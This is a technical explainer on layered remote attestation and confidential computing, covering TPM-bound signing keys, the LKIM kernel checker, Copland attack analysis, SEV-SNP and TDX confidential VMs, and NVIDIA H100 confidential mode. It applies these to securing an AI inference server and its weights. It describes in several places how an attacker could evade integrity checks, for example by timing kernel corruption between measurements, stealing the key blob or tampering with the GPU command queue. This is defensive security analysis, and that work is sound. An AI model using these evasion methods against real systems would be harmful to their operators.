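The attestation system has four layers. The bottom layer is the boot measurements in the TPM. In the second layer, the kernel enforces the SELinux rules and runs the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which hashes selected programs as they start and blocks any that have changed. The third layer is the attestation manager, a small program that receives a verifier's request and runs the checks in order. The top layer contains the programs that do the checking, including LKIM, and `tpm_sign`, which uses the TPM to sign the results.

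Thomas and colleagues assume a strong attacker who can log in with full administrator rights, change many of the files, send the machine any message and boot it in any state he likes. He can also corrupt the running kernel and quickly repair it. He can't alter the hardware or the firmware that starts the boot. They also assume that he can't quickly corrupt the kernel at a moment timed to fit an attestation, and hasn't tailored his rootkit to this particular attestation system.

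### A signing key that depends on the boot

A verifier accepts the results only if the attestation manager has signed them. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2025) warn in their slides about the same project, *Layered Attestation of a Cross Domain System*, that compromising the signing key invalidates every attestation result. They found the key hard to protect because it is long-lived.

The key is usable only inside the TPM. Outside, it exists only in encrypted form, as a **key blob**, packaged with a policy for its use. The policy tells the TPM to sign only when five registers hold approved values:

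| Register | What the boot process records in it |
|---|---|
| 4 | A small starter program called the shim, then the bootloader |
| 7 | Boot security settings |
| 8 | The options that the bootloader passes to the next stage |
| 9 | The initial file system and the kernel |
| 11 | The program that starts system services, the SELinux policy and the IMA policy |

A valid signature therefore shows that the machine booted correctly, and the measurements under it have to show what has happened since.

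Legitimate updates also change the registers, and the administrator must then replace the key. Alternatively, the administrator can use a TPM feature that keeps the same key and accepts a newly signed list of approved values. This option requires a different signing key for each TPM key's policies, or an attacker could apply one key's policy to another.

The registers don't tell the TPM which program is asking for a signature. On a correctly booted machine, the attacker's program could ask as well as `tpm_sign`. The designers' solution was to keep the key blob secret:

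1. While the machine is off, the blob sits inside a second layer of encryption. The TPM opens this layer only during a correct boot.
2. A boot script has the TPM open it, then puts the blob in a file that only `tpm_sign` may read under the SELinux rules. The script then extends register 11 with the value "ok", so the TPM won't open the outer layer again until the next boot.
3. For each signature, `tpm_sign` sends the blob to the TPM along with the data. The TPM checks the registers, signs the data and doesn't keep the blob.

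This breaks the third maxim, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker who briefly controls the kernel can ignore the SELinux rules and read the blob from the file or from `tpm_sign`'s memory. He can't extract the key, but he can have the machine's TPM sign anything. Repairing the kernel doesn't stop him, because the registers still show a correct boot. Rebooting wouldn't help either if he can still run a program on the machine, because a correct boot restores the same register values.

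The proposed remedy uses **localities**, labels that identify where a command to the TPM came from. The kernel would attach a certain label only to commands from `tpm_sign`, and the key's policy would require that label. The blob would then not need to be secret. An attacker who controlled the kernel could still get signatures, since the kernel attaches the labels, but he couldn't take anything that would let him keep signing after he lost control. Linux has no standard way to send commands with the flexible localities this needs, and SELinux can't yet control who uses them, so Thomas and colleagues recommend adding both.

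### Why the kernel check comes first

Suppose the attacker has corrupted the kernel and installed a configuration file that lets confidential messages through. The machine must pass two checks, one on the file and one on the kernel.

| | File check first | Kernel check first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the checks | The kernel is corrupt | The kernel is corrupt |
| First check | The kernel shows the checker the approved file. **Pass** | LKIM finds the corruption, unless the attacker has just repaired the kernel |
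| Between the checks | The attacker repairs the kernel | The attacker must corrupt the kernel again |
| Second check | LKIM finds a healthy kernel. **Pass** | The kernel can show the checker the approved file only if the attacker was fast enough |

If the file check comes first, the attacker can take weeks to corrupt the kernel and only has to repair it quickly, before the kernel is checked. If the kernel check comes first, he also has to corrupt the kernel quickly, between the two checks. Thomas and colleagues expect this to be much harder, because corrupting a kernel takes careful work that undoing the change may not require. Their system therefore checks the kernel first, then the SELinux policy, the configuration files and the filter's programs, and finally signs the results.

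Rowe proved a general version of this argument. Suppose a machine measures its components from the bottom up, every check passes, and yet one component was corrupt when the machine measured it. Then the attacker must have done one of two things. Either he corrupted the component's measurer, or something the measurer relies on, *after* that had passed its own check, or he corrupted something deeper in the system. Rowe calls this the "recent or deep" theorem. The proof is short:

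1. A healthy measurer running on a healthy kernel would have detected the corrupt component. So the measurer, or something it relies on, was corrupt at that moment.
2. That corrupt part had passed a check of its own earlier. If it was healthy then, the attacker has corrupted it since, which is the recent case.
3. If it was already corrupt, whatever checked it must have been corrupt too, or have relied on something corrupt. This is the deep case.

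The theorem doesn't apply if someone has corrupted the root of trust. It also assumes in step 1 that an uncorrupted measurer always detects corruption. Rowe notes that real measurers can miss it, for example when a tool checks only some of a program's data structures.

### Listing the attacks that remain

When a system has more than a few components, it is hard to work out by hand which attacks a given order of checks could miss. *Orchestrating Layered Attestations* (Ramsdell, Rowe and colleagues, 2019) introduced **Copland**, a language for describing which component measures which, where, and in what order. *Automated Trust Analysis of Copland Specifications for Layered Attestations* (Rowe, Ramsdell and Kretz, 2021) then presented a tool that takes a Copland description and lists the ways an attacker could escape detection.

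In their example, a bank wants to know that a customer's browser has no malicious extensions before it approves a large transfer. A monitoring program checks the extensions, and antivirus software checks the monitoring program. In Copland this is

`@ks [av us bmon] +~+ @us [bmon us exts]`

The labels `ks` and `us` stand for kernel space, where the antivirus software (`av`) runs, and user space, where ordinary programs run. In the first bracket, `av` measures the monitor, `bmon`, in user space, and in the second, `bmon` measures the extensions, `exts`. The symbol `~` allows the two checks to happen in either order, and replacing it with `<` would require the antivirus check to finish first.

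The tool starts by assuming that the extensions are corrupt but every check passes. It then adds corruptions and repairs to the sequence until it satisfies four rules:

- If a corrupt component passes a check, the measurer or something it depends on is also corrupt.
- A component is corrupt only if the attacker corrupted it earlier.
- If the attacker repaired a component and it is corrupt now, he corrupted it again in between.
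- A component that the attacker has corrupted stays corrupt until he repairs it.

When a rule allows several explanations, the tool follows each one separately. It is guaranteed to cover every attack within the model, because any attack it doesn't list takes the attacker at least as much work as one it does.

The tool found five attacks for the version with `~`. Rowe and colleagues then excluded recent corruptions, deep corruptions and dependencies they hadn't listed, which left one attack. In that attack, the corrupt monitor approves the extensions, the attacker repairs the monitor, and the antivirus software then finds nothing wrong with it. With `<` in place of `~`, the same restrictions left no attacks.

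A larger version of the example has six measurements, some of them made from separate virtual machines that the hypervisor protects. The number of attacks depended heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Attacks found |
|---|---|
| None about which components depend on which | 2,478 |
| Dependencies known | 40 |
| Dependencies known, and the hypervisor-protected measurers are safe | 24 |
| Dependencies known, and no corruption during the attestation | 12 |
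| All of these | 0 |

The longest of these searches that Rowe and colleagues timed took about four minutes on a 2018 laptop. A designer can use such a list to see which assumption removes the most attacks, then look for a way to make that assumption true.

Thomas and colleagues analysed their message filter in the same way. When the attacker could corrupt anything at any time, the tool found successful attacks, as they expected. They then assumed that the attacker could not change the firmware, change the security policies without a corrupt kernel, or corrupt anything during the boot or the attestation. When they also excluded attacks that exploit LKIM's dependence on the kernel, no attacks remained. If they dropped any of these restrictions, the attacker could succeed again.

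### Getting the results to the verifier intact

The analysis by Rowe and colleagues assumes that an attacker can't alter a result after a check has produced it. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, a program measures a virus checker and gives the result to the virus checker to pass on. If the virus checker is corrupt, it can replace the result that would have exposed it. The attacker can then avoid detection without a recent or deep corruption, even though the measurements happened in the right order.

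Separate keys can prevent this. Ramsdell and colleagues describe a company that checks computers before letting them join its network. A protected part of the computer checks the kernel and signs the result with its own key. The ordinary part then lists the installed software and signs that list with a different key. An intruder in the ordinary part can falsify the list but can't forge or alter the result of the kernel check. The message filter uses one key for all its results. It relies on SELinux to protect them until `tpm_sign` runs, and that protection fails if the kernel is corrupt.

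The verifier also needs evidence of the order in which measurements were taken. Having every program add its result to the same TPM register isn't enough, even though the register's final value depends on the order. Rowe points out that a corrupt virus checker could add all the expected values itself, in the expected order, even if nothing had been measured. Rowe therefore gives different measurers their own registers and restricts which programs can extend each one.

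The software that carries out the checks must also follow the order in the Copland description. *An Infrastructure for Faithful Execution of Remote Attestation Protocols* (2020) treats this as a critical property to verify. The message filter's attestation manager comes from a toolkit called Maestro, whose developers have computer-checked proofs that it follows the description.

### What the tests caught

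Thomas and colleagues tested the message filter on a desktop computer with a four-core Intel processor. They attacked each layer above the firmware:

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Change each item that the boot process measures, one at a time | The signing key became unavailable |
| Load a malicious module into the kernel | The next LKIM check detected it |
| Replace the SELinux policy while the kernel is corrupt | The policy check detected it |
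| Replace each of the filter's programs with a malicious version | Attestation detected every change that the attacker hadn't undone, and IMA can stop the programs from starting |
| Replace the attestation manager or the checking programs | IMA stopped them from starting |
| Use a corrupt kernel to switch off IMA | This worked, and an attacker could then replace LKIM with a fake that always reports a healthy kernel |

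The evidence for the kernel check is thin because it rests mainly on one ready-made module, which the security company Invary published to test its own product. According to the 2025 slides, the project used Invary's version of LKIM, so the result doesn't show how well LKIM would detect a rootkit written to evade it.

Thomas and colleagues did not try two other attacks: sending the verifier an old set of signed results, and forging new ones from outside the attestation system. They argue that the nonce would expose old results and that the attacker couldn't get the signature needed for forged ones. Both arguments are reasonable, but the second depends on the key blob staying secret.

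The tests also used a software emulator instead of a real TPM. They therefore show that the policies on the key work as intended, but not how well a physical chip would protect the key or how long it would take to sign.

Attestation slowed the machine only slightly, even when it ran every 15 seconds:

| Task | Without attestation | Every 15 seconds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests filtered in 10 minutes | 84,060 | 82,956 | 1.3% fewer |
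| Web server requests per second | 9,846 | 9,652 | 2.0% fewer |
| Time to compile the Linux kernel | 775.5 s | 793.6 s | 2.3% longer |
| Time to create a process | 32.9 µs | 34.3 µs | 4.4% longer |

One attestation took 5.48 seconds on average over 100 runs, including 5.05 seconds for the kernel check. Because the machine attested every 15 seconds, it was attesting more than a third of the time.

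### When the kernel checker depends on the kernel

LKIM depends on the kernel it measures in two ways, and both break the fifth maxim. It gets its information about the kernel from the kernel itself, through a Linux feature called eBPF, so a rootkit that recognised LKIM's requests could answer them with false data. IMA, which checks LKIM, is also part of the kernel.

Older versions of LKIM could avoid the first loop because they ran in a separate virtual machine and read the kernel's memory from outside, through the Xen hypervisor. Thomas and colleagues dropped this design because few people now run Linux that way, and they recommend a new version for a widely available hypervisor. They also sketch, but did not build, a version that uses a confidential virtual machine.

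For now, they consider it hard enough to fool LKIM from inside the kernel. Pendergrass and McGill were less confident about running LKIM there, writing that this offers "none of the trust benefits" of the separate virtual machine. This matters less against a criminal using a common rootkit, who may never have heard of LKIM, than against the attacker assumed in the draft SL5 standard, who would certainly have the resources to study it.

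Running LKIM outside the kernel would not help against an attacker who can corrupt the kernel during an attestation. After the kernel check ends, he has roughly 0.4 seconds before the machine finishes the other checks and signs the results. He may have longer if LKIM has already passed the part of the kernel he wants to change. Thomas and colleagues assume nobody can do this, but they didn't measure how long such an attack would take. Finding a kernel bug may take months, but an attacker who already has one could write a script to exploit it again whenever an attestation starts.

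### Applying the design to an AI server

Unlike an AI system, the message filter has no GPU or model weights, and each of its programs handles one small message and then exits. Some of the design would still work on the hospital's rented machine. The verifier could require a kernel check before the checks on the inference server and the weights. The kernel could start a new copy of the database tool for each query, so that a malicious query couldn't affect the next one. The TPM could hold the attestation key and sign only after an approved boot.

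The inference server is harder to fit in. Loading a large model takes too long to do for every prompt, so one server process handles prompts from many users. The second maxim would require repeated checks of its memory while it runs. Thomas and colleagues call such checks delicate because they depend on the particular program's source code, and the team made them only for the kernel. The Applied Physics Laboratory has adapted LKIM to some application software, but an inference server also keeps much of its data in the GPU's own memory.

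Sun and Evans (2026), in *Composable Attestation*, propose a scheme for AI that would combine separate attestations of a language model's software environment, hardware, weights and libraries into one proof, so that an operator could update one part without attesting the rest again. They describe the design but report no tests of it. They require the proof to be the same whatever order the components come in. Such a proof can't show whether the kernel check came before the check on the weights, so the verifier would need separate evidence of the order. Without it, a rootkit could make the program that hashes the weights return a false result, remove itself before the kernel check, and leave the same proof as an uncompromised machine.

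## Isolating layers with confidential virtual machines and enclaves

Giving each layer a separate key does not protect it from another layer that can read the key in memory. The hospital's inference server has to hold the weight key and then the decrypted weights in memory, where an intruder who controls an ordinary hypervisor can copy both.

In a confidential VM, the processor encrypts the VM's memory with a key the host never receives, stops the host from altering that memory unnoticed, and signs a report of what the VM contained when it started. The VM's owner no longer has to trust the hypervisor with the VM's secrets, although the hypervisor still schedules the VM and can shut it down.

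### Memory the host can't read or swap

The two main designs for servers are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, describes how AMD's works. A small security processor on the main chip generates a different random key for each VM, even when two VMs boot the same image, and loads it into the memory controller. The controller encrypts data as it is written to the memory chips and decrypts it as it is read back.

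Encryption alone doesn't stop the host from tampering with data it can't read, because the host controls which physical memory sits behind each address the VM uses. The host could save the encrypted page that holds a list of revoked users, wait until the VM adds a name, and then put the old page back. The VM would decrypt the old page without detecting the change.

SEV-SNP prevents this with a table that records who owns each page of physical memory and the address where the page should appear. The processor blocks the host from writing to the VM's pages. If the host substitutes a different page, the processor marks it as not yet accepted and raises an exception inside the VM when the VM next uses that address. The VM should then stop, because if it accepted the same address twice, the host could switch between the two pages at will.

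In TDX, Intel-signed software called the TDX Module does much of the work of isolating VMs. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes how the module runs in a reserved region of memory that the host can't access, has the processor generate a key for each VM, and controls the mappings of each VM's private memory. Host software that tries to read that memory gets only zeros.

Neither design fully protects against someone who tampers with the running hardware, and the host can still learn something from timing and from which pages the VM uses.

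### Launching a VM on SEV-SNP

The host starts the VM, but the security processor keeps a record of everything the host puts into it. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) sets out the process:

1. The host asks the security processor to begin a launch and passes on the owner's policy, which can forbid debugging, for example.
2. The security processor loads the VM's memory key into the memory controller. It also generates four keys for encrypting messages between itself and the VM.
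3. The host supplies the VM's initial memory one page at a time. The security processor adds each page to a running hash, then encrypts it.
4. The security processor writes the four message keys into an encrypted page inside the VM.
5. The host ends the launch. The security processor stores the final hash as the **launch measurement**, and the VM can run.

Apart from two housekeeping fields, the hash in step 3 is

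`new digest = SHA-384(old digest ‖ hash of page ‖ page type ‖ permissions ‖ address)`

As with a TPM register, the host can't change a byte, move a page or load the pages in a different order without changing the result.

The host supplies the initial memory unencrypted, so the image must not contain any secrets, as *The Road to Trust* (2024) points out. The weights and keys can be sent only after somebody has checked the report. A tampered VM could run until then. The owner can prevent this by signing the expected measurement in advance, so that the security processor aborts the launch if the actual measurement differs.

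The launch measurement typically covers the VM's firmware, kernel, initial file system and boot options. It doesn't cover programs that the VM later loads from disk, which could include the inference server. The company can extend the measurement to these programs by putting a hash of the disk's contents in the measured boot options. Linux can then check each block of the disk against that hash when it reads the block.

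### Separate measurements on TDX

A TDX launch follows a similar course, but TDX keeps five measurements:

| Register | Usual contents |
|---|---|
| MRTD | The VM's firmware |
| RTMR0 | Firmware data and settings |
| RTMR1 | Kernel, initial file system and boot options |
| RTMR2 | Operating system applications |
| RTMR3 | Reserved |

The TDX Module fixes the first register's value when the launch ends. Software in the VM can extend the other four while the VM runs, just as a machine extends TPM registers.

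*They don't care about this* (2026) notes that SEV-SNP and SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting part of a single program, report one measurement each. This makes updates less convenient. If the company changes only the kernel, a TDX verifier needs a new expected value for RTMR1, while an SEV-SNP verifier needs one for the whole launch image. An SEV-SNP VM can get separate registers by running a virtual TPM, a TPM implemented in software.

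### Tying a public key to the report

An attestation report shows that an approved VM exists somewhere, but not that the verifier is connected to it. A compromised machine could forward the verifier's challenge to an approved VM, return that VM's report, and receive the secrets meant for that VM.

Both designs prevent this with a 64-byte field that the VM fills in before the hardware signs the report:

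1. The VM generates a key pair and keeps the private key in its encrypted memory.
2. The verifier sends a nonce.
3. The VM hashes the nonce together with its public key and puts the result in the field.
4. The verifier checks the report, recomputes the hash, and uses that public key to set up an encrypted connection.

The compromised machine can still forward the report, but it doesn't have the private key, so it can't read what the verifier sends.

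### From the signature back to AMD or Intel

AMD's security processor signs reports with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). An intermediate AMD key signs the VCEK's certificate, and AMD's root key signs the intermediate key's certificate. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to keep their own copy of the root certificate, because an attacker on the network could substitute a false one.

The chip derives the VCEK from a secret set at manufacture and from the security version numbers of its firmware and microcode. The derivation omits the code hash that DICE would include, so two firmware builds with the same security version numbers share a VCEK.

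Suppose AMD fixes a serious flaw and raises a version number from 10 to 11. The chip now has a new signing key, which version 10 can't compute. Version 11 can still compute the old key, so that VMs can recover data they encrypted before the update. Verifiers must therefore set a minimum version, or an attacker who stole the old key could keep forging reports.

The host can also configure new firmware to keep signing with an older version's key for a while, which gives customers time to fetch the new certificates. The attestation report lists both the running version and the version whose key signed the report, and the verifier should apply its minimum to the signing key's version.

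All of this depends on the secret in the chip. Asad and colleagues cite an attack in which researchers extracted the seed for these keys from AMD's first SEV-SNP processors. The seed was enough to forge reports for any firmware version.

Signing takes an extra step on Intel machines. The processor first produces a report with an authentication code that only the same machine can check. An Intel program called the Quoting Enclave checks the code and signs the report, producing a **quote** that anyone can verify. A second Intel program certifies the Quoting Enclave's key with the machine's Provisioning Certification Key, for which Intel issues a certificate. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), the Provisioning Certification Key reflects the security level of the machine's firmware. The quote also includes the TDX Module's version number.

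A verifier that ignored these version numbers would accept a validly signed quote from a machine with a flawed TDX Module. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) examined TDX 1.5 for Google, in collaboration with Intel. That version had added nearly 35,000 lines of code, mainly to move running VMs between machines and to run VMs inside other VMs. The review found one flaw that let the host fully compromise a VM and four that could leak the TDX Module's own memory. Intel has fixed all five, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers.

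### Enclaves, VMs and containers

Designers can protect part of a program or a whole virtual machine. An SGX **enclave** contains part of one program and excludes the operating system. The enclave can't make system calls, so it relies on untrusted software outside it for files and network connections. A confidential VM runs ordinary software with few changes, but its owner must trust a whole guest kernel.

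An AWS Nitro enclave is a small VM that Amazon's hypervisor creates from part of a customer's larger one. It has no disk or direct network connection, and it communicates only with the larger VM. This protects it from the customer's administrators and from malware in the larger VM. But the isolation comes from Amazon's hypervisor, so the customer must still trust Amazon.

Confidential containers usually place each **pod**, a group of containers deployed together, in its own confidential VM. An agent program inside the VM loads the containers.

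| Unit | What the evidence measures | What the owner must trust | What can share keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX enclave | The enclave's initial code and data | Intel's hardware and firmware, the enclave's code | Code in the same enclave |
| Confidential VM | The initial image and, on TDX, later entries by the VM | AMD's or Intel's hardware and firmware, the guest kernel and its services | Everything in the VM, unless the owner divides it further |
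| AWS Nitro enclave | The enclave's image, including its kernel and application | Amazon's hardware and hypervisor, the enclave's kernel and application | Everything in the enclave, but not the larger VM |
| Confidential container | The pod's VM, and the containers if the agent checks or records them | The same as for a confidential VM, plus the agent | Containers in the same pod |

Pods that share a VM also share its kernel and memory key. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) describes attestation for individual pods on TDX, using RTMR3 to record an agent's configuration and key. A verifier can use this kind of evidence to identify a pod, but it doesn't stop a compromised kernel from reading every pod in the VM.

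The hospital's service could use two confidential VMs, one for the inference server and one for the database tool. Each would have its own memory key and its own attestation report, and the key service could send the database password only to the second. An intruder who took over the database tool's kernel would still be outside the VM that holds the weights. The weights also need protection in the GPU's memory, which the VM's memory key doesn't cover.

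### Four privilege levels inside one VM

SEV-SNP can also divide a single VM into four privilege levels, numbered from 0 (most privileged) to 3. Each page of memory has separate read, write and execute permissions for each level. Level 0 starts with full access and grants permissions to the others. A level can change the permissions of less privileged levels, but it can't grant more than it has or raise its own. These levels are separate from the usual division between the kernel and ordinary programs.

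In the simplest arrangement, the kernel runs at level 0, and an intruder who takes over the kernel controls the whole VM. Alternatively, a small program called a Secure VM Service Module can run at level 0, with the kernel at level 2. The kernel then has to go through the module to accept new memory or start another virtual processor. The kernel can't read the module's memory, so the module is a good place to keep secrets. *PS-UIE* (2026) notes that existing systems use such modules to provide virtual TPMs, manage keys and protect the kernel's integrity.

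Each of the security processor's four message keys corresponds to one of the four levels. The module erases the level 0 key from the page where the kernel could find it, so the kernel cannot request reports as level 0. Each report includes a level, so a verifier can require a report from level 0 before trusting the virtual TPM.

*Cabin* (2024) also uses the levels to confine untrusted programs inside a confidential VM, and *The Road to Trust* uses them to build enclaves there. TDX has no such levels, but version 1.5 lets a confidential VM contain smaller VMs.

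### A proposed home for the kernel checker

Thomas and colleagues sketched a way to use all four levels to address two weaknesses of their message filter. The kernel checker, LKIM, depends on the kernel, and an attacker who briefly compromises the kernel can gain lasting use of the signing key.

| Level | Component | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Memory allocator | Controls which memory the other components can use |
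| 1 | Key manager, possibly a virtual TPM | Holds the signing keys where the kernel can't read them |
| 2 | Linux kernel | Runs the ordinary system |
| 3 | LKIM | Reads the kernel's memory but can't change it |

LKIM could then inspect the kernel's memory directly. Thomas and colleagues did not build this design, so their tests of the message filter do not show how well the design would work.

One difficulty is that LKIM would run at a less privileged level than the kernel it checks. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the allocator hide LKIM's memory from the kernel using page tables, which map a program's addresses to memory. But a kernel normally controls its own page tables. Level 0 would protect LKIM's pages better by giving level 3 permission to use them and giving level 2 none.

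Even then, a corrupt kernel could remove permissions from level 3, since it is allowed to restrict any level below its own. This could stop LKIM from reading the pages it needs to check. The host could also block the check by never giving LKIM any processor time. Neither attack would let the check finish, so a verifier should treat a missing result as a failure.

### Keeping secrets after the VM shuts down

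Thomas and colleagues were unsure whether SEV-SNP could store a secret and return it only to a later VM with the same launch measurement, so they assumed the key manager would need new keys every time the VM started. AMD's specification describes a command that largely removes this doubt, and Linux makes it available to VMs as `SNP_GET_DERIVED_KEY` (*The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, Linux kernel documentation).

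The command doesn't store anything. It recomputes a key from the chip's secret and facts about the VM, much as DICE does. If the VM asks for its launch measurement to be included, the calculation is roughly

`key = KDF(chip key, level, host data, owner's key, list of chosen inputs, launch measurement)`

"Host data" is a value that the host supplies at launch, and "owner's key" is the key that signed the expected measurement, if the owner provided one. The VM can encrypt a file with the resulting key and shut down. If the same image starts again on the same chip with the same settings, it can compute the same key and decrypt the file.

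A modified VM gets a different key. It can't get the original key by leaving the measurement out, because the list of chosen inputs is itself an input, and changing it changes the key.

Software in a VM can request keys only for its own privilege level or a less privileged one. The key manager at level 1 could therefore have a storage key that the kernel at level 2 can't obtain, provided the kernel never gets level 1's message key.

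There are some limits:

- **Updates:** a new kernel changes the launch measurement and therefore the key. The owner could instead use the signing key and a version number as inputs. A VM can't request a key for a higher version than its own, so this works like Google's versioned sealing keys.
- **Moving to another machine:** a key based on one chip's secret is useless on another. AMD also allows a root key that moves with the VM, but a separate VM called a migration agent supplies it, and the owner must trust that agent too.
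- **Interference by the host:** the host can change its own input or turn off the use of the chip key. This doesn't reveal the secret, but it can make the data unreadable.
- **Old copies:** the host stores the encrypted file and can return an earlier version of it. The derived key would open that version too.

### Malicious input still gets in

A confidential VM keeps the host out of its memory but does not make the software inside it safer. Thomas and colleagues describe Linux in such a VM as "just as vulnerable to data-driven attacks and rootkits" as Linux running normally. The hospital's inference server must still accept prompts from users and results from the database. If a malicious prompt exploits a bug in the server, the attacker's code runs inside the VM, where the processor decrypts memory for it as it does for any other code there.

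The attacker could then read the weights and other users' prompts from the server's memory. If he also took over the kernel, he could request a new report, and its launch measurement would still have the approved value, as a TPM's boot measurements would. He could put the hash of his own public key in the report, and a verifier that checked only the report would send him the next secret.

Privilege levels limit the damage an attacker can do but don't prevent all of it. A key manager at level 1 could keep its private keys secret, but the attacker might still be able to ask it to use them. It couldn't protect the weights this way, because the inference server needs them unencrypted.

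The host can also send the VM malicious input. It supplies the VM's network traffic and disk data, and responds to many of its hardware queries. The VM must check these responses before using them, so TDX systems allow only a limited set of hardened device drivers. A bug in one of those drivers could let the host take over the VM without breaking the memory encryption.

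## Extending keys and attestation to the GPU

A confidential VM can decrypt the model's weights without exposing them to the host, but the GPU does most of the arithmetic and also needs the weights and prompts unencrypted. On an ordinary GPU, the host's administrator can read the GPU's memory through the channels used to manage the card. An intruder with physical access could also record the traffic on PCIe, the connection between the processor and the GPU. The hospital's records would therefore lose the VM's protection as soon as the inference server sent them to the GPU.

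NVIDIA addressed this with a confidential mode, introduced on its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and kept in the newer Blackwell generation. In this mode, the GPU encrypts traffic between itself and the VM, blocks the host from most GPU memory, and signs reports about its firmware and settings. The other end of the encrypted connection must be a confidential VM on an AMD or Intel processor.

Much of the system is proprietary, so researchers at IBM and Ohio State University had to work out how it operates. They published their findings in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026). They modified NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver to record its activity on H100 machines, intercepted calls to an encryption library, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents and talks. Their account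 of the parts they could not observe is informed speculation.

### How the GPU starts

The confidential mode reserves most of the GPU's memory, for example 90%, as a protected region that the host can't reach. The GPU leaves this region unencrypted, whereas a processor encrypts the memory of a confidential VM. The memory chips sit in the same package as the GPU, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes an attacker who opens the package and probes the connections inside.

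Three small security processors on the GPU share the work:

| Processor | Main jobs |
|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts first and checks the firmware of the GSP |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and agrees on keys with the driver in the VM |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Checks signed commands, decrypts incoming data and wipes memory |

Separate hardware called copy engines moves bulk data and encrypts or decrypts it on the way. Gu and colleagues' findings and NVIDIA's own white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), together give roughly this sequence:

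1. The host switches the confidential mode on and resets the GPU.
2. The FSP's read-only boot code checks NVIDIA's signature on the FSP's firmware. On some boards a separate security chip checks it as well.
3. The driver in the VM tells the FSP where to find the GSP's first code, and supplies its hash, public key and signature. The FSP checks them and starts the code.
4. The driver and the GSP agree on a master secret.
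5. The GSP's first code checks and starts the GSP's main firmware. The GSP also checks and starts SEC2, in steps that take place out of sight inside the chip.
6. The VM requests the GPU's attestation report and checks it. Only then can programs use the GPU.

The signature checks keep out firmware that NVIDIA didn't write, but an old NVIDIA release with a known flaw still passes because its signature is valid. The check in step 6 has to catch such releases.

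### Forty-four keys from one secret

For step 4, the driver and the GSP use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a protocol by which devices authenticate, report measurements and agree on session keys. The two sides exchange messages from which each can compute the same secret, but an eavesdropper can't. From this master secret they derive 44 keys on an H100:

| Used with | Keys | How they divide |
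|---|---|---|
| GSP | 6 | Commands and memory transfers, with a key for each direction, plus a key for each of two kinds of memory error |
| SEC2 | 6 | An encryption key and an authentication key for each of three uses: ordinary programs, kernel drivers and memory wiping |
| Copy engines | 32 | Eight engines, each with a key for each direction, separately for ordinary programs and kernel drivers |

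These keys last for one session, and the GPU destroys them when it resets. Unlike DICE keys, they don't depend on the measurement of any code. Someone who stole one copy-engine key could read recorded data that had moved in one direction through that engine, but couldn't compute the other 43 keys, provided the derivation is one-way.

The separation is weaker inside the VM. The kernel driver takes part in the SPDM exchange and passes the ordinary programs' keys to CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on the GPU. An intruder in the inference server could find the keys used by the server's CUDA software, while an intruder in the guest kernel could get all 44 keys. The keys differ by copy engine and privilege level, but not every program has its own, because all the channels on one engine share that engine's keys.

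### Six paths across an untrusted connection

The H100 can't read the VM's private memory, so the driver encrypts data there and copies the result to a **bounce buffer**, shared memory that the host can also read. The GPU fetches the data from the buffer, checks and decrypts it, and puts it in the protected region. Results return the same way. Decryption fails if the host changes a message. It also fails if the host resends an old one, because both ends count the messages.

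Gu and colleagues traced six kinds of traffic between the VM and the GPU. The encryption or signatures covered the contents, but the host could often see or alter the information around them:

| Path | Protection | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Encrypted contents | Queue positions, message sizes and other labels |
| Memory transfers with the GSP | Encrypted contents | Timing, which reveals roughly how much data moved |
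| Reports of memory errors | Encrypted contents | A pointer that shows when a new error arrives |
| Management of memory shared between processor and GPU | Signed set-up commands, then encrypted commands | The queue that carries the set-up commands |
| Orders to wipe memory | Signed commands | The commands themselves, and the signals that report completion |
| CUDA programs and their data | Probably encrypted, with keys that CUDA requests from the driver | Largely unknown |

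The command queue was the clearest leak. To find it, an attacker on the host has to locate a table of addresses in the VM's large memory. The table's first entry is its own address, so he can check one location per page until he finds a value equal to the address where it is stored. He can then use the table to find the queue, where an unencrypted field can reveal the type of some commands with high accuracy.

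The attacker can also change the pointers that mark which command comes next. Gu and colleagues warn that this could repeat, reorder or drop commands, though they don't demonstrate such an attack. They recommend encrypting the queue's labels along with the commands.

The timing test covered 4,394 transfers between the VM and the GSP. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes. An observer could therefore tell large transfers from small ones, but that is far less information than they would need to read a prompt.

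SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so it can't protect the signals it sends when it finishes wiping memory, and the host could forge one. Gu and colleagues call this a possible risk and couldn't explain why NVIDIA designed SEC2 that way. They also noticed that older drivers used one key for both wiping memory and other kernel commands, whereas newer drivers use separate keys.

None of these experiments recovered weights, prompts or keys. But they reveal least about CUDA, which carries the weights and prompts and is therefore the path most important to the model owner. CUDA's code is closed, and the researchers could see which keys it requested but not everything it did with them. They reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team before publication and do not mention a reply.

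### Registers the host can still read

The host normally controls a GPU by reading and writing its control registers. The confidential mode hides most of them. To see how many remain, Gu and colleagues read the H100's whole 16 MB register space, four bytes at a time, on one GPU in ordinary mode and another in confidential mode:

| Result | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 locations) |
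| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

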